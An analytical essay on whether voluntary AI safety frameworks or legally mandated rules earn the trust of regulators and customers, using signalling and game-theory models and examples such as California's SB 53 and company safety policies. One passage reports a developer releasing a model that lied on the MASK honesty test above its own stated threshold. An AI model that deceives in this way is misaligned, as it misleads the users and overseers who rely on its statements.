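# Do voluntary AI safety frameworks or mandated rules build trust with regulators and customers?

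## What voluntary frameworks and mandated rules are, and whose trust they seek

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of safety commitments that an AI developer adopts although no law requires it to. A mandated rule is a safety duty that a law or a regulator imposes, with a legal penalty for breach. In mixed forms, the developer chooses whether to join a scheme or what to promise, and the law gives that choice consequences. Much of the debate concerns frontier safety frameworks. These are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test their most advanced models for, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and what safeguards they then apply. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

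Voluntary frameworks and mandated rules both respond to the difficulty of judging from outside how careful an AI developer is. That depends on how hard its staff tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model before release, how well they guard the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief could use to run the model elsewhere), and who has the authority to delay a launch and whether that person ever uses it. A hospital choosing an AI system sees almost none of this, and neither does the official deciding whether the hospital's supplier needs inspecting. Both have to rely on what the developer tells them, or on what somebody else compels the developer to do and disclose.

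A published framework only partly solves the problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict what the company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ, so they do not prove how carefully a company manages risk or whether it follows its framework.

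### Trust and trustworthiness

A receiver is anyone who reads a developer's commitment and acts on it. Trust is a receiver's willingness to rely on a developer whose conduct the receiver cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is the developer's actual disposition and ability to do what others rely on it to do. A developer can have the disposition without the ability, or the reverse. For example, a company may sincerely intend to protect its model weights from theft but lack the security engineers to do it, or it may have the engineers but drop the promise when a rival pulls ahead.

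Because receivers see so little, they can trust a developer more or less than it deserves. A clinic might hand patient records to a company with an attractive policy but poor security, or it might turn away a careful company because its policy was dull or nobody read it, and end up with a worse supplier. Raising trust therefore helps only when a commitment raises it more for careful developers than for careless ones, so that receivers can tell them apart.

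A commitment can also change how much trust a developer deserves. The prospect of a fine gives a careless company a reason to take more care, even if its customers don't know about the fine. Whether trust depends on a commitment being voluntary or mandated is therefore a different question from whether trustworthiness does. Customer surveys can measure trust, but judging trustworthiness requires a record of what the company did.

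The people behind these instruments have often named trust as a purpose. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a voluntary pledge that the White House obtained from AI companies, lists trust as one of three principles, with safety and security, and describes a duty to "earn the people's trust". California's legislature made a similar claim for a binding law. In the findings of its 2025 act on frontier AI, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, it declared that greater transparency can advance public trust. The governor's press release, quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), went further and said the act "builds public trust". Neither the White House nor the legislature defined trust or proposed a way to tell whether it had risen, though the White House's word "earn" implies that trust should depend on conduct.

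### What each receiver decides

Customers decide whether to buy and how much of their data to share. A business that builds its own product on a developer's model may inherit operational failures and legal liability from the developer, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues give for assessing frameworks in public. A private chatbot user makes a smaller decision, usually with less information.

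Regulators decide how closely to inspect, what proof to demand and whether the existing rules are enough. A regulator that trusts a developer may accept the developer's own account instead of asking for tests or documents. If that trust is misplaced, the mistake affects more people than a customer's would, because others rely on the regulator's judgment.

Investors decide whether to fund a company and on what terms. A safety commitment matters to them because it helps them judge the company's exposure to accidents, lawsuits and new regulation. But an investor may trust a developer to make money without trusting it to be careful, so a rising share price or a large funding round is weak evidence of trust in a company's safety.

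The same commitment can reassure one group and worry another. A firm promise to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold should reassure a regulator, but a customer who depends on the next release, or an investor who has paid for it, might see the promise as a risk. Findings about one group therefore can't be assumed to apply to the others, and any claim that a commitment builds trust needs to specify whose trust and for what decision.

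### Five forms, from self-chosen to imposed

The most voluntary frameworks are policies that companies write for themselves. The oldest is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates from September 2023 and is now in its ninth version. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it "our voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks, and its own board approves any change.

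Some voluntary pledges are made to a government and have its political backing. In July 2023 seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted commitments that the Biden administration had brokered (Fortune, 2023). The commitments included adversarial testing before release and security for model weights, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

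The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act bind companies whether or not they sign the code. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the code adds no duties and serves as guidance on meeting those in the Act. The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and "more legal certainty and trust" than companies that prove their compliance another way.

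California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers still decide which thresholds and safeguards to include.

The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The act resembles the laws of California and New York but is the only one of the three to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, beginning in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

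| Form and example | Who chose the commitment | Legal penalty for breach | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The developer chose to have one and wrote it | None of its own | A reviewer whom the company commissions, about once a year |
| Pledge to a government: the 2023 White House commitments | Each developer chose to join; the government brokered the text | None | No named auditor |
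| Code attached to a law: the EU code of practice | Each developer chooses whether to sign a common text | None beyond those of the AI Act | Signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office |
| Duty to publish and follow one's own framework: California's SB 53 | The state requires a framework; the developer writes it | Up to $1 million per violation | No compulsory audit |
| Law requiring outside audits: Illinois' SB 315 | The state requires a framework; the developer writes it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | An independent auditor every year from 2028 |

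### Choice, penalty and checking

Choice, penalties and outside checks are separate properties of a commitment, and the table shows that they don't always match the labels "voluntary" and "mandated". People who call a commitment voluntary tend to mean that the developer chose it, that nobody will punish a breach, and that nobody outside the company checks. "Mandated" suggests the opposite on all three.

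Voluntary frameworks and mandated rules differ in how much choice they leave a developer. Anthropic chose both to have a policy and what to put in it. SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework but leaves it most of the choice of content. A pledge can also be less freely chosen than the word "voluntary" implies. Companies making one know the government is watching and may act if they backslide, as Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

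The same commitment can be either voluntary or mandated. A September 2024 essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays deployment or development until it does. Companies can adopt such a commitment themselves, and regulators could enforce the same one. METR sets extracts from the companies' policies beside the matching passages of the EU code and SB 53. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and both official texts also deal with thresholds, though in different ways. Signatories of the EU code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches setting thresholds. Comparing a voluntary commitment with a mandated one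 may therefore also mean comparing promises of different strength.

A company can abandon a purely voluntary commitment whenever it likes, and Wildeford thinks the immediate consequences are usually small, though there can be some. Customers and the press may react, and courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a voluntarily promised safety practice can become a standard by which a court judges the whole industry. SB 53 also restricts voluntary statements more directly, by forbidding a developer of frontier models to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from those models or how it manages that risk, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. One company can therefore have a policy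 it calls voluntary and a legally required framework on overlapping subjects, and a customer who has read only one may not know which promises the state can enforce.

Of these properties, outside checking depends least on whether the rules are voluntary or mandated. The White House commitments included some third-party oversight, but Fortune noted at the time that the companies and the government had not specified who would audit the systems or hold anyone accountable. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review of its compliance with its own policy about once a year. SB 53, a binding law, requires no audit. Anthropic's policy therefore goes further than the law on checking, although Anthropic picks the reviewer, and the review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

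Illinois makes audits compulsory. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But according to Levi and colleagues, the developer hires the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the act and the internal controls that support it. Since the developer writes its own framework, a company that promises little could presumably pass.

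Penalties and checking also depend on each other. A fine deters a company only to the extent that someone is likely to discover the breach. With a one in ten chance of discovery, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which is small for the developers with the heaviest duties under SB 53, whose yearly revenues exceed $500 million. Checking without a penalty can still inform customers, who may leave because of a breach.

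### Why comparisons of "voluntary" and "mandated" can mislead

Suppose a researcher shows one group of customers a company that follows its own policy, and another group a company that must obey a law with fines and yearly audits. Trust in the company under the law comes out 12 points higher on a scale of 100. The researcher has changed all three properties together, so the 12 points are a sum:

difference in trust = effect of imposition + effect of penalty + effect of checking

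The effects of compulsion, penalties and audits might be 0, 0 and 12, in which case a voluntary policy with the same auditor would have earned the same trust. They might also be −5, 7 and 10, in which case customers prefer a company that chose its own commitments, but the fines and audits outweigh that preference. The result is equally consistent with both explanations. Changing two properties at once would still leave their separate effects unknown. To isolate the effect of choice, the researcher must compare a chosen commitment with an imposed one that has the same content, penalty and checking. A full design would test all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no properties, because the effect of a penalty may depend on whether anyone checks.

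Real laws seldom supply such comparisons. The largest developers already had frameworks when SB 53 took effect. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings but said that not all of these developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The act required them to have a framework and added a penalty at the same time. A study of trust in those companies before and after the act could not separate the effects of these two changes from each other, or from the effects of other events in the AI industry during that period.

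Illinois' law mainly adds checking to what California's requires, though it also raises the maximum fine for repeat violations, so the step from one to the other comes closer to changing a single property. But both states use the same thresholds of computing power and revenue to define which developers they cover, so largely the same companies will be subject to both laws. If a customer trusts one of these companies more in 2028 than in 2027, there will be few similar developers subject only to California's law to compare it with.

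## When a self-chosen commitment works as a signal and when it fails

Signalling theory, a branch of economics, explains how people and companies can prove hidden qualities to others. Here the sender is an AI developer, and its hidden quality, which economists call its type, is whether it is careful or careless. The receivers are the customers, regulators and investors who have to guess its type. The theory gives conditions under which a voluntary commitment should raise trust only in careful developers. It also explains why a law can improve what developers do and still leave receivers unsure whom to trust.

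### Markets with hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens to a market when buyers can't see quality. His main example was used cars, where bad ones are called "lemons". Sellers know how good their cars are, but buyers know only how good such cars are on average, so they won't pay more than an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars therefore keep them, which lowers the average. Buyers then offer less, and owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

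In Akerlof's example, no cars sell when buyers can't see quality. Suppose that cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. If buyers could see quality, every car would sell, because each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. When they can't, a price of 1 attracts only cars of quality 1 or less. Those average 0.5, so a buyer values one at 0.75 and won't pay 1. At any price p up to 2, the cars on offer average p/2 in quality and are worth only 0.75p to a buyer. Above 2, owners offer every car, but a buyer still values one at only 1.5.

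Something similar could happen to AI developers. Testing a model thoroughly costs money and delays its release. If customers can't tell which developers do it, they pay careful and careless developers the same, and the careful ones earn less. Economists call this adverse selection. A safety scheme with this problem attracts the participants who least deserve the trust it confers, as later happened with privacy seals for websites. The pressure on AI developers may be worse than in Akerlof's market, because a used car's quality is fixed, whereas a developer can respond by taking less care.

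Akerlof wrote that trust is important in these models, and he listed institutions that can restore it, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Sellers choose to offer a guarantee or build a brand, while the state usually imposes licensing. Akerlof explained why a market might need such remedies, but not whether chosen or imposed ones work better.

### What words alone can convey

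The simplest remedy would be for careful developers to say that they are careful. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the sender can make or break it without penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses how much a receiver can learn from such a statement. The amount depends on how far the sender's interests differ from the receiver's.

Suppose a developer's carefulness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants its leniency to match that number. The developer knows its own number but wants leniency that is higher by an amount b. It can't credibly report the exact figure, because if the regulator believed such reports, the developer would exaggerate. It can credibly make only rough statements. If b is 0.1, the regulator can distinguish at most two messages. Developers below 0.3 in effect say "not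 very careful" and receive leniency of 0.15, the average for their group. The others say "careful" and receive 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If b is 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from the developer's statements.

In this example, "careful" covers every developer from 0.3 to 1, so it is much less precise than the admission. A regulator should learn more from a developer that admits a weakness than from one that praises its own safety culture.

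In practice, developers' interests may differ from regulators' by more than a small amount. If every developer, careful or careless, wants as much trust as it can get, all of them will choose whichever words earn the most trust, and regulators and customers will stop attaching any meaning to them. A voluntary framework is cheap talk to the extent that the developer loses nothing by breaking it.

### Costly signals

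Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a signal can reveal a quality that can't be observed directly. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be but can see the applicant's education. Spence assumed, for the sake of argument, that education does nothing for productivity. Education can still identify the productive applicants if they find it easier to get than less productive applicants do.

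In his example, productive workers produce 2 and the others 1, and employers pay people what they expect them to produce. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive one 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs a productive worker 0.75 and an unproductive one 1.5. Only productive workers therefore get that much education, so employers are right to expect 2 from those who have it and 1 from those who don't.

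Economists call this outcome separating, because the types act differently. In a pooling outcome they act alike, and receivers learn nothing about type from the act. For a safety commitment to separate developers, it must satisfy

cost to a careful developer < value of a reputation for care < cost to a careless developer

In Spence's model, education shows employers which workers are productive but doesn't make anyone more productive. A safety commitment could likewise identify careful developers without making any model safer. Signalling can also be wasteful. Suppose half of workers are worth 2 to an employer and the other half are worth 1. If nobody gets a diploma, everyone earns the average, 1.5. If the productive workers get a diploma that costs them 0.75, employers can tell the two groups apart, but productive workers keep only 1.25 and unproductive workers earn 1, so both groups are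 worse off.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains 5 if regulators and customers are certain that it is careful, and proportionately less if they are unsure, so it gains 2.5 if they think there is a 50% chance that it is careful. Keeping a safety commitment costs a careful developer 2, because it already does most of what the commitment requires, and costs a careless one 8. Regulators and customers assume that a developer that doesn't sign is careless.

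If everybody can see a breach, a careful developer gains 3 by signing (5 − 2). A careless one would lose 3 by signing and keeping its word (5 − 8), and would gain nothing by signing and breaking it, since the breach would be visible. Only careful developers sign, so regulators and customers are right to trust a signature.

Now suppose outsiders cannot see a breach. Careless developers sign and ignore the commitment, at no cost. Careful ones also sign and, by assumption, keep their word. Receivers learn nothing from a signature, so they judge signers by the share of careful developers in the industry. If half are careful, signing is worth 2.5. A careful developer gains 0.5 after the cost of 2 for keeping the commitment, while a careless one gains the full 2.5. If only 30% are careful, signing is worth 1.5, and a careful developer no longer gains by signing. The threshold is 40%, where 5 ×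 0.4 = 2. Below it, careful developers have a reason to leave, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market. Once they have left, a receiver who works this out has no reason to prefer signers to non-signers.

An auditor could reverse this without any fine. Suppose the auditor exposes a fraction d of breaches before receivers decide whom to trust, and never wrongly accuses a careful developer. With 30% careful, the probability that a signer with a clean record is careful becomes

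0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − d))

This exceeds 40% once the auditor catches about 36% of breaches, which makes signing worthwhile for careful developers again. Careless developers still sign, but receivers recognise more of them as careless.

A mandated rule requires every developer to do what the commitment describes. If the regulator detects 20% of breaches, the expected fine for a breach is a fifth of the full amount. Leaving reputation aside, a careless developer that would save 8 by breaking the rule complies only if the full fine exceeds 40. A careful developer would save only 2, so it complies once the fine exceeds 10. If the fine is high enough for both, regulators and customers can rely on what developers do, but compliance doesn't show them which developers would have done the same without the law.

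Conduct is enough for some purposes. A hospital that wants its records encrypted needs only a law requiring encryption and a developer that complies. The developer's type matters for anything the rule doesn't cover, such as a danger the legislature didn't foresee, or if a later government repeals the rule. A careful developer can still show its type by doing more than the law requires, if the extra effort meets Spence's condition.

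In a mixed form, developers choose whether to sign, and the law fines any that sign and then break their word. A careless developer gains at most 5 by signing falsely, so an expected fine above 5 deters it from signing. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 25. The mandate requires a fine above 40, because it takes a larger penalty to make a careless developer comply than to keep it from signing. Under the mixed form, receivers can identify the careful developers, but the careless ones stay outside the scheme and carry on as before. In this example, the mixed form is therefore better at showing receivers whom to trust, while the mandate does more for safety. The example has only one round of decisions, whereas population models with sanctions also follow how developers imitate each other over time.

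### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost immediately or later, and by whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word. It extends the distinction the political scientist James Fearon drew in 1997 between "tying hands" and "sinking costs" in threats between states.

Quek then tested the four kinds in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that one country was threatening another with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

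| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | If the sender keeps its word | Average rating at cost 0 / 2 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | 4.45 / 4.18 / 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | At once | It has still lost the money | 3.42 / 2.99 / 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | It still pays | 4.00 / 3.85 / 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | At once | It recovers some or all of the cost | 3.11 / 4.04 / 4.95 |

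For tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may suggest a lack of resolve. High-cost signals were more credible than costless ones for tied hands and sunk costs, but for installment costs the difference was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels.

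The rows aren't directly comparable, because a threat that required no sacrifice scored 4.45 with one wording and 3.11 with another. Members of the public judging an imaginary war are a poor stand-in for regulators judging an AI company. The experiment also measured only whether people believed the threat, so it can't show whether they were right to believe it.

If the pattern does carry over, developers would do best to back a commitment with early spending that makes it cheaper to keep. A company that has already built a secure facility for its model weights saves less by dropping its promise to protect them. Many voluntary frameworks instead rely on tied hands, where a company that breaks its word loses reputation, but only if somebody notices. Quek points out that with installment costs, the sender may stop paying. A company that promises a yearly outside review can cancel it, unless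 something else, such as a contract or a law, requires it.

### Two attempts by AI companies

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The brief classes public commitments to test models as tied hands, investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in interpretable models as a reducible cost. It also lists licensing requirements under sunk costs. However, if a government requires every developer to buy the same licence, paying for it reveals little about any one developer, though the requirement may show that the government is serious.

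The brief's study of private companies contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks, how the company tested for them and what it did about them. Researchers interested in those risks received it well. But it was less effective as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, according to the brief, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. Customers already widely used the older model it ran on, which is presumably why OpenAI hadn't published comparable tests. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concludes that not all signals are intentional. People judge a developer by everything they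 see it do, including actions it never meant as statements about safety.

Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and concludes that the delay made the company's safety commitments more credible.

A delay that gives up revenue distinguishes a careful company from a careless one only if the careless company would have found it harder to delay. That might have been true in Anthropic's case if its leaders valued avoiding a race and so regretted the lost sales less. But a company also gives up little by waiting if its product isn't ready or it lacks the computing power to serve many customers, and outsiders had little way to rule out either explanation.

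Toner also sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until late 2023 (Fortune, 2024). According to the New York Times, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reprimanded her for the brief and called it dangerous to OpenAI. By the brief's logic, praise for a competitor is more credible from someone who suffers for giving it, though that doesn't make the praise correct.

In April 2026 Anthropic used both methods. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for a broad release, and gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic presumably lost sales by this. But it also publicized an exceptionally capable model, which might attract investors and large customers, so outsiders can't assume that its restraint left it worse off overall.

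### What silence reveals

Crawford and Sobel's sender can say anything, but a company whose test results others can verify can only stay silent or tell the truth about them. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed that silence can be as informative as speech in that case.

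Suppose five developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and receivers know the five scores but not which developer earned which. If nobody published, receivers would credit everyone with the average, 50. The developer with 90 therefore publishes. The remaining four average 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes, and the last two average 20, so the developer with 30 does as well. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and receivers can infer its score.

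If this always happened, governments would have no need to require disclosure. But the argument assumes that developers lose nothing by publishing. If publishing loses them the equivalent of 15 points, the developer with 30 would end up with 15 by publishing and 20 by keeping quiet. It therefore stays silent, and outsiders can't tell it from the worst developer. For AI companies, the loss may be far greater than an auditor's bill. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, points out that the evidence outsiders need may compromise a company's security, its intellectual property or its users' privacy. He adds that a legal requirement to share information spares a company the commercial risk of sharing it alone.

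Silence is also ambiguous when a developer may have nothing to report. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of never having run the test and can't prove it. Receivers credit an untested developer with the average, 50. The developers with 10 and 30 can stay silent and pass as untested, so receivers should value a silent developer at about 41, and the developer with 50 still publishes. A rule that required everyone to run the test would remove this ambiguity, even if publication stayed voluntary.

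The argument also depends on receivers noticing what is missing, because a company can publish good results on one measure and leave out poor results on a related one without saying anything untrue. And it assumes that the company cannot lie, but companies can lie about most safety claims unless somebody checks them. A law that punishes false statements, as California's SB 53 does for claims about catastrophic risk, can therefore make voluntary disclosure more informative without requiring companies to disclose more.

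### Conditions under which the signal fails

A commitment can't separate careful developers from careless ones if it is equally hard for both. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) compares signals from AI developers with those of animals. A gazelle that leaps high at the sight of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a weak gazelle can't copy it. Some poisonous frogs warn off predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have the same colours. A published list of ethical principles is closer to the frog's colours, since any company can write one. Making a commitment more expensive doesn't necessarily help. If it requires a large compliance department, it might cost a big careless company 3 units and a small careful one 6. With a reward of 5, only the careless company would sign. Rosenstock also notes that a developer that spends enough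 on a signal to be convincing may be unable to compete.

Undetected breaches have the effect shown in the worked example, and they are hard to avoid in AI because so much of the evidence is confidential. Brundage thinks the problem is difficult but not hopeless. Inspectors can check chemical factories for weapons production without revealing trade secrets. For AI, he suggests neutral auditors who could confirm a claim without publishing the evidence, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. He also argues that the 2023 White House commitments had not achieved credibility, since the public still distrusted AI and policymakers wanted to go further. This is weak evidence about the commitments, because people may distrust AI for reasons that no safety pledge addresses, and a legislator can believe a company's promise and still want it in law.

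Even a visible and costly commitment is a much weaker signal if the developer can rewrite it at will. In the worked example, the careless developer doesn't make the commitment because keeping it would cost 8. But if that cost arises only when a dangerous model is ready, a developer that can change the text the week before can benefit from the reputation until then and avoid the cost. A careful developer may also want to revise its commitment, because it has learned that a safeguard doesn't work or because circumstances have changed. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model, and receivers had to judge for themselves which kind of revision this was. A developer could make that judgment easier by committing to a notice period or to an outside reviewer's consent. But it would give up flexibility,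 and Brundage accepts that some developers may be unwilling to give up that much.

The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many commitments can hide a breach, especially a gradual one. Rosenstock observes that a dishonest grocer can cheat more easily with a loose unit such as a "bushel" than with "5 kg", because customers tolerate small changes in what a loose term means. Several small changes can add up to a large one. Even a precise number isn't enough if the commitment leaves open which models it covers. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a threshold that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in the newsletter Model Republic, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the threshold didn't apply to a model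 designed for coding.

A clear commitment may also be too hard for most readers to judge. If only a third of customers can tell a strong framework from a weak one and the rest ignore both, the reward in the worked example falls from 5 to about 1.7, and the careful developer no longer recovers its cost of 2. Experts can help, but they may find that a document promises more certainty than it gives. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, concluded in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card overstated how far outsiders could verify its contents, and found similar limitations in system cards from OpenAI and Google. Readers who can't follow the detail often look for a single score. Once developers know that readers reward the score, they have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which makes it a worse guide to how careful they are.

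Finally, a commitment can bring a smaller reward when its receivers want opposite things. Suppose a promise to halt development gains a careful company 5 with regulators but loses it 4 with customers. The net reward is 1, less than the cost of keeping the promise, so even a careful company has no reason to make it. The company might be tempted to reassure regulators in private and tell customers that no delay is likely. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that addressing two audiences in public can make a sender more or less credible than addressing each in private. If a company tells regulators in front of its customers that it will delay a dangerous model, it risks losing some of those customers, which gives the regulators more reason to believe it.

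## Models of developers, users and regulators with and without enforcement

Unlike the signalling example, evolutionary game theory doesn't assume that everyone reasons correctly. A modeller lists the strategies open to each group, works out what each strategy earns against the others, and lets members of a group copy whoever is doing better. Strategies that earn more than average spread, and occasional random changes keep rare strategies from disappearing for good. In a common version, a developer that compares itself with a rival copies the rival with probability

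1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much more the rival earns and β is how strongly earnings guide imitation. If the rival earns 4 more, the probability is 60% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 1. The model's output is a long-run pattern, in which one strategy may take over or several may rise and fall in cycles.

### Punishing carelessness or punishing broken pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize. Careful development costs more, and careless development is 1.5 times as fast in the main simulations. The prize is worth 10,000 and a careful developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, which is 100 per round. Developers that finish together share the prize. A careless winner loses everything if a disaster occurs. The table shows roughly what each developer can expect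 per round, excluding the small sums it earns along the way.

| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster | Both careful | Both careless | One careless, one careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 for the careless, 0 for the careful |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 for the careless, 0 for the careful |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 for the careless, 0 for the careful |

When the risk from carelessness is 20%, both developers do better if both are careless. At 60%, each does better by being careless whatever the other does, yet both would get more if both were careful (50 each instead of 30). At 90%, a developer with a careful rival does best by being careful too. In Han and colleagues' model, the race needs governing only when the risk is between about 33% and 78%, because carelessness is better for both developers below that range and carefulness spreads without help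 above it.

If an institution or the rival punishes every careless developer by slowing it down, this encourages care when the risk is between 33% and 78%. But if the punishment is severe and does the punisher little harm, it also suppresses much of the careless development below 33%, where carelessness would have earned both developers more. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in risky races, but the risk may be unknown while a technology is new.

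Their alternative lets each developer offer a safety pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree, and only a developer that then breaks it faces punishment. Some developers refuse to pledge and are openly careless, while others pledge and cheat. A third group keeps its pledges and punishes cheats, but is careless if the rival refuses to pledge. A fourth keeps its pledges but leaves the punishing to others, and a fifth is always careful without pledging.

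When racing carries a 20% risk, two developers that refuse to pledge earn 60 each, while two that pledge and keep their word earn 50 each. Nobody punishes refusal, so it spreads. At 60% risk, two that keep their pledges still earn 50 each. A developer gains nothing by refusing, because its rival then races too and both earn 30. A developer that pledged and then cheated would earn 60 if it went unpunished. But efficient punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind. Pledging therefore spreads when the risk is high enough to justify care, and nobody has to measure the risk. Some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Punishment by an institution gave similar results.

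Developers in this model choose whether to pledge, but face a sanction if they pledge and then cheat. In the abstract of the paper's 2022 journal version, Han and colleagues call the commitments "binding and sanctioned" and consider them closer to law-enforced regulation than to soft law, meaning rules without legal force. They suggest that developers could use legal contracts. Their result therefore doesn't support a company policy that carries no penalty. Without the sanction, a developer that cheats and faces a 60% risk earns 60, while the developer that trusted it earns nothing. The model also differs from California's SB 53, which penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks but doesn't let large developers opt out.

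The pledge is also mutual, whereas a company that publishes a framework on its own gets no such assurance from its rivals. The case against over-regulation depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, a careless developer loses its own gains and nobody else is harmed. If a disaster also did 75 of harm to the public per round for each careless developer, equal to what that developer stood to gain, carelessness would be better overall only below a risk of about 17%, instead of 33%. At risks between 17% and 33%, developers that refused to pledge would still race unpunished while exposing the public to harm. The scheme is therefore most attractive where the developers taking the risks would also suffer the losses.

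A mandated rule can also be so weak that it makes products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a non-evolutionary model in which one company builds a general AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share the profits. For a range of profit splits, a low minimum standard led the first company to invest less in safety, and the product ended up less safe than with no rule. Other minimum standards made the product safer and both companies richer. Without a rule, the companies would not reach this outcome because at least one of them would gain by departing from it.

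### What makes a regulator enforce the rules

The institution that Han and colleagues describe always punishes cheats. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *Trust AI Regulation?* by treating regulators as a third group with its own interests. This treatment is especially plausible when a government delegates enforcement to private audit firms.

A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer whether to comply with the rules, and a regulator whether to enforce them. In the main simulations, a user gains 4 from a safe system, and a developer gains 4 from each adoption, less 0.5 if it complies. A regulator receives funding of 4 when a user adopts, and enforcement costs it 0.5. If it enforces, it imposes a penalty of 1.5 on a careless developer, at a further cost of 0.5 to itself. Complying pays a developer if

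penalty × share of users who adopt × share of regulators who enforce > cost of compliance

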